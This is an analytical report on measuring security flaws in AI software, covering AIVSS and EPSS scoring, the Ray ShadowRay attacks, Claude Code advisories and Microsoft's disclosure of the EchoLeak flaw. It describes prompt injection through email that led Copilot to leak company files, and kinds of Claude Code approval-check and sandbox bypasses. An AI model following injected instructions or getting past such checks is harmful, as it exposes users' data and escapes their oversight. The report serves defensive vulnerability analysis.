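The threat multiplier is 1 if the flaw is under attack, 0.97 if demonstration code exists, and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. Its default is 0.97. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

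OWASP mentions a flaw whose score rises from 2.1 under CVSS to 7.1 under AIVSS. A feature total of 6.5 with the default multiplier and weak defences would produce this:

2.1 + (7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97) = 7.08, or 7.1 after rounding

When most of the score comes from the uplift, OWASP sensibly advises operators to restrict the agent's tools, memory or autonomy, because patching the technical flaw would leave most of the risk in place.

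The arithmetic is harder to defend because it shrinks the differences between flaws. The same agent would raise the PyTorch loading flaw from 9.3 to 9.7, reducing the gap between the two flaws from 7.2 points to 2.6. For an agent with all ten features and a flaw under attack, the formula becomes CVSS + (10 − CVSS). Every such flaw therefore scores 10 before mitigation, and the scores no longer help to decide which one to fix first.

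The mitigation factor can instead make severity scores too low. For an agent with strong defences, it multiplies a flaw's score by 0.67, which reduces the maximum from 10 to 6.7. The flaw can therefore never be rated above medium, even if attackers are successfully exploiting it. OWASP calls 0.67 a provisional value that it will revise with data from real deployments.

The ten features also count equally, although some have little to do with a particular flaw. Working with other agents adds as much to the score as having powerful tools, even when the flaw affects only the tools. Some harm may count twice, because the CVSS version 4.0 score already covers damage to other systems. Scorers already disagree about some metrics, and each of the ten judgements gives them another chance to disagree.

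OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because the difference between 5 and 6 isn't the same as that between 9 and 10. It also says to treat scores in the same severity band as equal. This is good advice, but the AIVSS formula adds and multiplies CVSS scores, which have the same limitation.

AIVSS scores are also hard to use for comparing products because they depend on the installation. Two companies that run the same agent with different permissions should get different scores for the same flaw. This helps a company decide what to fix or restrict, but a table of AIVSS scores for competing agents would need to hold permissions and defences constant.

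OWASP's project is also working on a version of SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) for agents. SSVC uses a decision tree to turn a few answers into a recommended action, which avoids the false precision of adding up points. CISA already publishes such answers for many CVE records. For the PyTorch loading flaw, it recorded no exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and total technical impact. The recommendation still depends on the quality of the record. CISA gave CVE-2024-7804 the same answers on automation and impact and recorded that demonstration code existed. Until huntr withdrew that record, these answers made it look more urgent than the real flaw.

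## Ray and the measurement of exploitation

Severity scores estimate how much harm a flaw could do, whether or not anyone has used it. Measures of exploitation track which flaws attackers have used, and they can reverse a ranking based on CVE records. TensorFlow has more than 400 records, but none was on the US government's list of exploited flaws in June 2026. Ray, a framework for spreading AI work over many machines, has one record that its maker disputes, and attackers have used that flaw to take over thousands of servers.

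### A disputed record

Ray joins machines into a cluster so developers can train or run models too large for one machine. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users. A cluster receives code to run, called jobs, over a network, and in 2023 it didn't check who was sending them. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, researchers at the security firm Bishop Fox discovered this in August 2023. MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), published on 28 November, has a severity score of 9.8 and the tag "disputed".

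Anyscale responded two days later in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had fixed four other flaws reported around the same time, but not this one. Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so anyone who can reach the job interface already has permission to run code. It therefore puts the security boundary outside the cluster and tells operators to keep untrusted machines from reaching the cluster. It also feared that operators would rely too much on a built-in login and neglect the security of the surrounding network.

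This position is coherent, and the TensorFlow and PyTorch projects take the same view of their own multi-machine features. Ray has a CVE record because outsiders reported the behaviour and MITRE assigned it an identifier.

The argument is weaker on what operators could be expected to do. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* points out that Ray's own deployment guide for Kubernetes, a common system for running clusters, encouraged a setting that opened the interface to every network. The industry experts Oligo spoke to hadn't heard of the interface or the CVE record. Anyscale acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add authentication in a later release as a second layer of defence.

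### The ShadowRay campaigns

In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had been using the flaw for about seven months. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines, and estimated that thousands of servers were compromised. The attackers mostly mined cryptocurrency on the expensive graphics processors, but they could also read passwords, database credentials and customers' data. The earliest trace of an attack dates from 5 September 2023, 84 days before the CVE record appeared.

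Anyscale responded on 27 March with a free tool that tests whether outsiders can reach a cluster's ports. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* acknowledges that the tool can miss an open port if a firewall forwards traffic from a different one, and that it can't tell whether the program behind an open port is Ray or whether it requires a login. Anyscale called the affected clusters misconfigured and had not yet released the promised authentication.

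A second group of attackers may have started as early as September 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that the group hosted its software on the code-hosting site GitLab until GitLab removed it on 5 November 2025. By 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub, where they lost their repository on 17 November and opened another the same day. By then, several criminal groups were competing for the same machines, and *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, 2026) reports that established botnets had joined them.

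Ray added an optional login in version 2.52.0, about two years after Anyscale promised it. Because the login is optional, a recent version number doesn't show that a cluster is protected.

The "disputed" tag also made the flaw harder to notice. Oligo Security found that many scanners ignored disputed records, and that the OSV database didn't include this one in March 2024, though it now does (*CVE-2023-48022*, 2023). Red Hat opened its tracking entry, *Bug 2387122 (CVE-2023-48022)* (2025), more than 20 months after publication. MITRE's record lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, while GitLab lists every version up to 2.49.2 as affected, so a scanner that followed MITRE literally would have missed most of the vulnerable clusters. Excluding disputed records from a count would remove this flaw, which attackers used for years, although excluding them seems sensible for something like PyTorch's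 max-pooling crash.

### Known-exploited lists

CISA maintains the best-known list of exploited flaws, and its staff decide what goes on it. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions: the flaw has a CVE number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and affected organisations have a clear action to take, such as installing an update. Failed attacks count, including those on honeypots (decoy systems set up to attract attackers), so a flaw can be listed even if no real system has been compromised. Demonstration code and scanning for vulnerable machines don't count.

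Other organisations use looser definitions. The security firm Expel reports exploit evidence for 4.2% of more than 1,250 AI-related CVE records, but it counts demonstration code and high predicted risk as evidence, so the share with confirmed attacks is probably lower.

The tracker page *PyPI tensorflow Vulnerabilities* has only 234 TensorFlow records, but like the tracker with 432, it shows none on CISA's list. Their agreement adds little confidence because both copy the list from CISA.

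For a long time, TensorFlow and Ray would have tied in a comparison based on CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*. In August 2025, 17 months after the first ShadowRay report, the catalog had 1,401 entries, and neither Ray nor Anyscale was among the vendors. CISA's assessment in the CVE record, dated 29 March 2024, records only that demonstration code exists, and nobody had corrected it when MITRE last revised the record in December 2025. The catalog's third condition, that a clear remedy exists, may explain the omission, because no Ray update dealt with the problem for two years.

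Ray was added to the list on 17 August 2026 because of a different flaw, CVE-2025-62593, which lets a malicious website run code on a developer's machine. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that federal agencies had until 20 August to fix it or stop using Ray.

The list also misses attacks that nobody detects or reports. According to SecurityWeek, CISA relies on security vendors, researchers, partners and its own daily searches of public sources, and aims to add a flaw within 24 hours of getting evidence. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) notes that staff update the list by hand, usually on US working days, so a weekend can delay an entry by two or three days. Attacks on hosted AI services and on the models themselves seldom qualify, because the flaws they exploit rarely get CVE numbers.

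Errors in the other direction also happen. Vumetric's *A year on, CISA realizes debunked vuln actually a dud* (2023) reports that CVE-2022-28958 stayed on the list for more than a year, even though a researcher had shown within two months that the original demonstration sent its request to the wrong address and proved nothing.

### How EPSS predicts exploitation

A list of past attacks doesn't help with a flaw that attackers haven't used yet. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and updates the estimate daily. It comes from FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) explains how version 3 works.

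The model uses 1,477 inputs to describe each CVE record, including the vendor, the type of flaw, words in the description, the CVSS answers, the record's age, published exploit code, mentions on Twitter, and whether penetration-testing tools can check for the flaw. Four sensor networks supply the outcomes by reporting which flaws attackers tried to exploit on which days. Training on these examples produces a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. FIRST publishes the scores but not the data or the model, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out, so outsiders can test the predictions but can't reproduce them.

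Two figures describe how well such a system works. Coverage is the share of attacked flaws that a rule would have told a company to fix. Efficiency is the share of the flaws it selects that attackers go on to try. Jacobs and colleagues scored every flaw on 1 December 2022 and compared the scores with attacks over the next 30 days:

| Rule for choosing flaws | Share of all CVE records selected | Coverage | Efficiency |
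|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Highest EPSS scores, same effort | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| EPSS score of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| CISA's list | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

CISA's list covers so little because the sensors recorded attempts against almost 8,000 flaws that month. Some of those attempts came from researchers, though Jacobs and colleagues doubt the share is large.

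This test was fairly easy for EPSS because most of the flaws were old and the model had trained on the previous year's attacks against many of them. New flaws are harder to predict. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) scored each flaw 30 days after publication, selected the top 5% under each system, and checked which flaws CISA listed during the following 180 days. Of the 40 CISA-listed flaws published between March and December 2025, 16 were in the top 5% for EPSS and five for CVSS. Of the 11 from the first quarter of 2026, three were in the top 5% for EPSS and four for CVSS.

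The CVSS results depend heavily on how ties are ordered. In the 2025 group, flaws that scored exactly 9.8 filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list, and there were more of them than would fit. With a different order among them, CVSS could have caught between three and nine flaws, still well short of the 16 that EPSS caught. In the 2026 group the range was one to five, so which system came out ahead there depends on the order of the tied flaws. EPSS was clearly better for 2025, but it still missed 24 of the 40.

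Those tests used version 4. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, the company behind the model, reports that version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on data from May 2026. On that data, a random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. Version 3 scored 0.779 on what seems to be the same measure in 2022, but this doesn't show that it is the best of the three, because the months and the flaws were different.

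CraftedSignal's *Active Exploitation of Code Injection Vulnerability in Ray* (2026) reports an EPSS score of only 0.37% for the Ray flaw that CISA listed in August. About four in every thousand flaws with that score should be attacked within a month, so one miss doesn't discredit the model. But EPSS's sensors may not detect attacks on this flaw, because they mostly detect known attacks on public-facing network equipment, and this attack reaches a developer through a web browser.

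### Adding up the probabilities

EPSS scores are probabilities, so adding them gives the number of flaws that attackers should be expected to try in the next 30 days:

**expected number exploited = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ**

Langflow, a visual tool for building AI agents, is a good example. Expel tracks 121 CVE records for it and gives EPSS scores for six:

1.0000 + 0.9984 + 0.8364 + 0.5627 + 0.2905 + 0.1735 = 3.86

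Attackers should therefore try to exploit about four of these six flaws within a month. The sum is valid even if the attacks are connected, as when one group tries several Langflow flaws together. The chance of at least one attack is harder to calculate, because the usual formula assumes the attacks are independent.

Expel also tracks 102 records for OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that users run themselves, and the three scores Expel gives for it add up to 0.15. Langflow has a similar number of records, but its three highest scores add up to 2.83, nearly nineteen times as much.

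That ratio would probably shrink if the sums included every record. If each remaining flaw had a score of 1%, Langflow's other 115 would add 1.15, for a total of 5.01, and OpenClaw's other 99 would add 0.99, for a total of 1.14. Langflow's total would be about four times OpenClaw's. A fair comparison needs all the scores, from the same day and the same version of EPSS.

Because an attempt anywhere in the world counts, the expected number doesn't forecast break-ins at a particular company. It also shares some weaknesses of CVE counts. A flaw without a CVE number adds nothing, and a flaw split into three records may add three times its probability. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) proposes a related metric for past attacks and gives an equation for the expected number of flaws that attackers have already used.

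### From disclosure to patch and attack

How long users were in danger depends on when the vendor released a fix, when the operator installed it, and when the attacks began. Three flaws in AI software show how much this can vary:

| Flaw | CVE record published | Fix | First known attack or CISA listing | Gap after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, CVE-2023-48022 | 28 November 2023 | Optional login about two years later | Attack on 5 September 2023 | −84 days |
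| Ray, CVE-2025-62593 | 26 November 2025 | Version 2.52.0 | Listing on 17 August 2026 | 264 days |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 2026 | Version 1.9.0 | Listing on 25 March 2026 | At most 83 days |

The Langflow code injection flaw has a 2026 CVE number, so its record was at most twelve weeks old when CISA listed it. Attackers probably exploited both listed flaws before CISA listed them, so these gaps are upper limits. For comparison, Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* gives a median of 80 days for flaws of all kinds in the first half of 2026, based on VulnCheck's data.

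A gap of 264 days sounds like plenty of time to install an update, but many companies are slow. Jacobs and colleagues cite research at hundreds of companies, where the median company fixed 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities in a month and a quarter of companies fixed less than 6.6%. If every open flaw had the same chance of repair each month, the share still open after 264 days, or 8.7 months, would be:

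median company: 0.845^8.7 = 23%

slow company: 0.934^8.7 = 55%

The median company would still have had the flaw on almost a quarter of its affected machines when CISA listed it. These figures are rough, because companies usually fix serious flaws first and the data are several years old. Companies may fix Ray more slowly than average. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* notes that people often install Ray as a Python package inside other AI software, so a company may not know where it has copies.

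Only the time to a fix is a direct measure of the vendor's response. Customers control much of the installation time, though vendors can shorten it with automatic updates or by hosting the product themselves. Clusters that Anyscale hosted already required a login during the first ShadowRay campaign. Adding these delays together in a comparison would count customers' slow installation against the vendor.

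CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a June directive to federal agencies, takes some of these differences into account. It sets deadlines according to four questions: whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they gain partial or total control. The deadlines range from three to 60 days, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. An exposed machine gets priority if attackers can automate the attack and gain total control, even when the flaw isn't on the list. CISA rates CVE-2023-48022 "yes" for automation and "total" for control, so an exposed Ray cluster would qualify as urgent even though the flaw wasn't on the list in 2025.

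### Counts of exposed servers

Lumelsky and Elbaz found more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet in November 2025, using Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. They compare this with a few thousand at the time of the first report. A caption in the same article gives the increase as tenfold, which would mean more than 20,000 servers at the start, so the true growth is uncertain.

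Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only a portion of the 230,000 exposed servers as vulnerable or already compromised. Some were honeypots, and others may have a login in front of them. The surest test would be to send each server a job, but researchers can't properly do that to a stranger's machine. The count also depends on the unit, since the first campaign's hundreds of clusters and thousands of servers refer to the same break-ins.

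These counts also leave out clusters on private networks, which an attacker who has broken into a company by another route can still reach. Anyscale's port checker could help measure the problem from the inside, because it sends results to a server and Anyscale may use them to estimate how common open ports are. But operators who run a security check are likely to be more careful than most, so the estimate would probably be too low.

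### Popularity and weakness

Attackers prefer widely used software, so a product with more known attacks may just have more users. Ray's history supports this objection. Attacks grew between the two campaigns even though the weakness behind CVE-2023-48022 stayed the same. Over that time, the number of exposed servers rose at least tenfold and more criminal groups joined in.

TensorFlow is also very widely used, but none of its flaws were on CISA's list, so popularity doesn't explain the difference between it and Ray. TensorFlow usually runs inside another program, so an attacker has to work out how each product passes data to it, and often can only cause a crash. Ray's job interface works the same way on every cluster, so one attack program can take over many clusters and their valuable hardware.

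Dividing the number of compromised servers by the number exposed removes part of the effect of popularity. Suppose attackers have taken over 1,000 of product E's 100,000 exposed servers and 100 of product F's 2,000. E has ten times as many compromised servers, but its rate is 1% and F's is 5%. Even these rates may make obscure products look safer than they are. A product with 50 users could have no protection and still have a rate of zero, because attackers have little reason to develop an attack that works on only a few machines.

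Jacobs and colleagues suspected that attacks follow market share, so about three quarters of the inputs to EPSS version 3 record which vendor's product a flaw affects. Vendors with fewer than ten CVE records got no input of their own. The vendor names came from NVD's product lists, which NVD no longer adds to every record. If version 5 still depends on those lists, it will have less information about a flaw in a small new agent framework than about one in a Microsoft product.

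Whether to correct for popularity depends on the decision. A company choosing between two agent frameworks should not correct for it, since attacks drawn by a product's popularity do as much damage as any others. Someone judging which team designs safer software should compare exploitation rates among similarly exposed installations and consider what an attacker gains from each flaw.

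## Published and unpublished fixes in Claude Code and Microsoft 365 Copilot

TensorFlow, PyTorch and Ray are open-source programs that people install themselves, so outsiders can read the code and follow most repairs. Many AI products are harder to inspect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's machine but usually updates itself. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents, runs on Microsoft's servers, where Microsoft can repair a flaw without outsiders noticing. How many fixes outsiders can count for each product depends heavily on what its vendor announces.

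### Claude Code's advisories

Claude Code reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands, and it should ask before doing anything risky. Anthropic publishes advisories for it on GitHub, and other databases copy them. Ecosyste.ms' *@anthropic-ai/claude-code* listed 20 advisories in about March 2026, 18 of them rated high. stack.watch's *Anthropic Claude Code* had 29 CVE records by 21 June, 12 from 2025 and 17 from 2026, although two concern the desktop app. At least three more followed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026) and vuln.today each describe one from late June, and rulestack's *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox redirect an Edit* (2026) describes one from November.

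The total number of Claude Code vulnerabilities recorded to date depends on the tracker page. Radical Notion's *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* lists 34, while its *Anthropic claude code Vulnerabilities*, a page for the same product under a slightly different vendor name, lists 26. The two pages probably overlap, so adding them would count many flaws twice. GitLab's *GHSA-9f65-56v6-gxw7* (2025) turned out to duplicate another advisory.

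stack.watch has 20 records up to February 2026, the same number as Ecosyste.ms, but each list contains one flaw that the other lacks.

Without the two for the desktop app, stack.watch's records fall into these groups:

| Type of flaw | CVE records |
|---|---|
| Allowing a command, file path or web address that needed approval | 11 |
| Acting on a project's files before the user has agreed to trust them | 7 |
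| Escaping the sandbox, the restricted area where commands run | 2 |
| Reading a forbidden file through a symlink | 2 |
| Other, including three records with no description | 5 |

Most of the first group arose because it is hard to judge what a shell command will do. Claude Code runs some harmless commands without asking, and researchers kept finding ways to write a harmful command that passed as harmless. In another flaw, Claude Code checked only whether a web address began with a trusted name, so an attacker could pass the check by registering a longer name that began the same way.

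According to nine of the 27 descriptions, an attacker would need to get untrusted text into the model's context, which usually means prompt injection. The CVE records cover the faulty checks that would have let the injected instructions do harm. Anthropic can fix those checks without making the model harder to mislead, so these fix counts can't replace measurements of attack success rates.

Some records are more informative when compared. Anthropic fixed a symlink flaw in version 1.0.120 of Claude Code and a nearly identical one in 2.1.7, so the first fix was either incomplete or later undone. Two other records, published eight weeks apart, describe flaws that let code run through plugins for Yarn, a package manager. Anthropic fixed both in version 1.0.39, and they may be a single flaw recorded under two numbers.

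The affected versions range from those before 0.2.111, in an August 2025 record, to those before 2.1.251, in the November 2026 record. Most records give only the version with the fix. A few also give the first affected version, so readers can estimate how long the flaw lasted. One flaw in the trust check affected versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, a span of 21 version numbers. The sandbox escape on vuln.today affected versions 2.1.38 to 2.1.162, a span of 125.

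### Automatic updates

Anthropic often states in its advisories that users on standard automatic updates already have the fix. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) reproduces a typical one. For these users, an advisory is a report of past exposure, whereas Ray operators usually need to act on one. Anthropic can also force users to update, as it did when it withdrew all versions of Claude Code before 1.0.24, according to an advisory on GitLab.

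A company that switches off automatic updates, perhaps to test each version first, still needs the advisories. Outsiders don't know how many copies are out of date, or whether anyone exploited a flaw before the update arrived. Thirty advisories for a program that updates itself may mean less exposure than three for a program that administrators update by hand.

Anthropic sometimes publishes a CVE record months after the fix. It fixed the web-address flaw in version 1.0.111, which *Claude Code Flaws Allow Remote Code Execution and API Key Exfiltration* (The Hacker News, 2026) dates to October 2025, but the CVE record appeared in February 2026. At least one of the 17 records for 2026 therefore describes a flaw fixed in 2025.

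### Repairs without a CVE record

The same article covers three flaws that researchers at the security firm Check Point found in Claude Code. Two have CVE numbers, including one with a severity score of only 5.3. The third scored 8.7 but has no number. It appears to match an advisory on GitLab about the question Claude Code asks when it starts in a new folder. The question didn't make clear that a user who trusted the folder was also letting Claude Code execute files in it without asking again. Anthropic rewrote the warning and thought the problem serious enough for an advisory, although one could argue that a user who clicked "yes" had given permission and that no security boundary failed.

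Other fixes had no advisory. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports a complaint by the researcher Aonan Guan about two ways to bypass Claude Code's network sandbox, which should block connections to servers that the user hasn't approved. One has a CVE number, but it is for a library that Claude Code uses, so stack.watch doesn't list it under Claude Code.

The other flaw has no number. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* reports that Anthropic added the fix to the library's public code on 27 March 2026 and released it in Claude Code 2.1.88 four days later, without mentioning it in the release notes. Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed the flaw before the bug report arrived. That may settle who deserves credit, but it isn't a good reason to omit a record, because users of older versions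 were exposed regardless of who found the flaw.

Open-source projects do this too. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar complaint from the firm Pillar Security about OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Anyone can read an open-source project's code, but someone who only counts advisories will miss a fix that has no advisory.

A vendor may also decide there is nothing to fix. 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명*, reports that Novee Security presented ways for outsiders to make Claude Code run in automated build systems, and that Anthropic replied that the behaviour was as designed. As with Ray, the count depends on where the vendor draws the security boundary.

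One flaw can also need several repairs. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* describes a flaw in the desktop app that let a malicious web page inside a project steal passwords and keys. Anthropic blocked the first route to the files, the researchers found another, and a later version closed both. This would count as one flaw but two repairs.

Having one team search several products avoids some of these problems. Manifold Security checked whether seven coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, would run commands hidden in a project's settings for Git, the tool that tracks changes to code. It found eight flaws, and four were still open when *클로드 코드·코덱스·커서 등 AI 에이전트 8건 결함, .git 설정으로 명령 몰래 실행* (송, 2026) reported them in September. About one flaw per agent is too few to rank the agents overall, but we can use the results to compare how the vendors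 responded to the same kind of report.

### EchoLeak and Microsoft's cloud CVE policy

In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a record of a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that its discoverers named EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved that email as background, it could follow the instructions and pass information from the company's files to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers, so customers had nothing to install.

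A few years earlier, such a flaw would probably have had no CVE record. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that a cloud fix reaches every user at once and usually requires nothing from them. Cloud providers therefore saw little reason to announce their fixes. SearchSecurity reports that in 2021 researchers from the security firm Wiz called for a separate system of cloud CVEs.

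Customers need to know about a flaw even after a server-side repair, because the repair stops further attacks through the flaw but doesn't recover stolen data or cancel a stolen key. Wiz's *Increasing transparency in cloud security* describes a flaw in Microsoft's Cosmos DB database service after which customers had to replace their access keys by hand. They weren't told clearly how long the flaw had existed, so they couldn't judge the risk to their data.

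Microsoft changed its policy in June 2024, promising in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to publish CVE records for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to do anything. It cited a new rule that CVE numbering authorities should assign a number if a flaw could cause significant harm *or* if someone other than the supplier has to act or assess the risk. A harmful flaw therefore qualifies even after the supplier has repaired it, but a vendor can still decline to assign a number because the rule uses "should".

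Microsoft tags these records "exclusively-hosted-service" so that customers planning patches can filter them out. These records now appear regularly. TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed* (2025) describes four from May 2025, and Security Point Break (2026) describes eight from May 2026, none with known attacks.

Microsoft's promise covers only critical flaws. If Microsoft repaired two critical flaws and 30 less severe ones in Copilot, it could publish two records and still keep that promise. Anthropic's advisories for Claude Code include one rated moderate and one rated low, so the two sets of records have different severity thresholds.

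Google also publishes CVE records for cloud services, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Critical 10/10 Microsoft Cloud Security Vulnerability Confirmed*, but that doesn't show that every serious flaw in its Gemini assistant gets one. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have made a promise like Microsoft's for the hosted versions of ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI has issued records for Codex, and according to Expel, all of Claude's exposure to CVEs is in Anthropic's agent tools. The two companies' records therefore mainly cover software that runs on users' machines.

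### Interpreting zero records

Suppose three hosted assistants, G, H and J, each have no CVE records for last year:

| Assistant | Flaws repaired | Publication policy | CVE records |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | Publishes every flaw | 0 |
| H | 40 | Publishes none | 0 |
| J | 15, none critical | Publishes critical flaws only | 0 |

The zero for G could mean that it has no flaws or that nobody looked for them. The zero for H results from the policy and would still be zero after 400 repairs. The zero for J suggests that the vendor found nothing critical, but it gives no information about lesser flaws.

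A simple formula shows how much the policy matters. If a vendor repairs *n* flaws and publishes each with probability *q*, then:

**chance of no records = (1 − q)ⁿ**

If a vendor repairs five flaws and has a 90% chance of publishing each fix, the probability that it publishes none is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so finding no published fixes would be strong evidence against five repairs. If the chance of publishing each fix is 10%, the probability is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and an outsider can infer very little from finding none. The formula assumes that the vendor decides about each flaw separately, so it doesn't apply to a vendor with a blanket rule against publishing, which would publish nothing however many flaws it repaired.

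Companies can make many security fixes without publishing them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives that figure for Anthropic's internal systems. An "issue" there may be a weak setting that no customer could have reached, so the figure is not comparable to Claude Code's roughly 30 advisories. But outsiders cannot tell how many of the 18,000 would have received CVE records if they had been in software that customers install.

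### Flowise and outside scrutiny

At the other extreme, Expel counts 96 CVE records for Flowise, an open-source tool for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. The count is cumulative, not limited to 2026, since the three records Expel describes in detail date from 2024 and 2025. The same table lists 50 for all of Anthropic's Claude products.

The difference arises partly because Flowise is open source. Researchers can install it, read how it handles each request, and test an attack without the vendor's permission. They may also earn money, since bug bounty sites pay for flaws in open-source AI projects.

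Security researchers can mostly use familiar methods to find flaws in AI software. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, searched three databases for vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components eligible for bounties on the site huntr. They found 3,790 matches, which came to 2,888 distinct flaws after they removed duplicates. Five researchers then read the descriptions, demonstrations and patches. They found only 41 cases in which the attack depended on something the language model did, such as writing harmful code that the program then executed. The team left out unclear cases, so the true number may be higher, but most of the flaws were clearly ordinary ones that a web security researcher would know how to find.

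Openness can't fully explain the counts, because Expel's figures for other open-source AI tools range from 30 for the model server Ollama to 161 for n8n, which automates workflows. Flowise also has weaknesses in its design. For a long time, it was easy to run without a login, and its feature for connecting outside tools takes settings from the user and can pass them to functions that execute code. Two of the three main flaws that Expel describes in Flowise came from that feature. If a Flowise server runs without a login, anyone who can reach it over the network may be able to take it over.

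Predicted attacks are also higher for Flowise than for Claude. The EPSS scores for Expel's three main Flowise flaws add up to 2.22, so attackers are expected to try about two of them within a month. The scores for the three Claude flaws add up to 0.54. That is a ratio of about four to one, compared with about two to one for total records. Three flaws per product is a small selection, and more attacks on Flowise may partly reflect how easily attackers can find its servers online. Still, scrutiny alone seems unlikely to explain flaws that attackers are so likely to use.

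No similar test is possible for a hosted assistant. If Copilot had the same flaws as Flowise, researchers would have to find them from outside, under Microsoft's rules for testing a live service, and Microsoft would decide which ones to publish as records.

### Policies at 264 AI vendors

A vendor can publish a researcher's finding only if the researcher can report it. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors receive such reports. They took the vendors from product lists by the market analyst Gartner, then searched bug bounty platforms, the web and the vendors' own sites for their reporting policies.

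They found a reporting channel at 168 vendors (64%). About 40% of all vendors paid for reports, 16% had a policy but did not pay, and 8% offered only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities, though about half of the companies that provide models did.

The 48 policies disagree about what counts. The table shows how often they accept or exclude some common types:

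| Type | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors agree most on policies that name a harm, such as access to another customer's data, and least on policies that name a technique or an unwanted answer. EchoLeak could be classified by technique, as prompt injection, or by harm, as a data leak, so two vendors could record the same report differently.

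The study measures written policies, and vendors may do better in practice. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, for example, but the company had published an advisory for a prompt-injection flaw. The researchers couldn't see private bounty programmes or internal testing, and may have missed some contact addresses. Gartner's lists also favour established products, so small vendors may do worse. Most importantly for fix counts, a company can accept and pay for reports without ever publishing a fix. The 64% therefore better reflects the share of vendors that make outside reporting straightforward than the share with a public record of fixes.

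### Developer discussions and CVE numbers

Developers often discuss security problems in public without requesting a CVE number. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 2.2 million discussions from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They started with models that had at least one download and one "like", then followed links to related GitHub projects. A language classifier, trained on a few hundred examples they had labelled by hand, helped them identify 312,868 discussions related to security. Only 320 of these were linked to a CVE number, or 0.102%, which is slightly above the paper's figure of under 0.1%.

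The 99.9% figure does not measure the share of AI vulnerabilities that have no CVE record. In a sample the researchers read, 13.3% of the posts were not about security. The most common theme in the rest, found in about a third, was incompatible software, such as a crash on an unfamiliar file type, and many of those posts describe no attacker. Several people may also discuss the same flaw, and a post can discuss a flaw that has a CVE record without linking to it.

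The search method makes the share smaller. The team used the classifier mainly to find posts without obvious words such as "vulnerability" or "CVE", and such posts rarely cite a CVE number. The classifier found nearly all of the 312,868 posts.

A rough correction is to remove the 13.3% and keep only posts about code execution flaws, which were 22.6% of the sample:

312,868 × 0.867 × 0.226 = about 61,300

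Even if all 320 links belonged to those posts, the share would be only 0.5%. This estimate is crude, partly because the sample drew about equally on the two sites, while GitHub supplied 97% of the posts. It is also a share of discussions rather than of flaws. The study is good evidence that much security work happens outside the CVE list, but it can't be used to work out what proportion of flaws the list misses.

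### Why vendors withhold details

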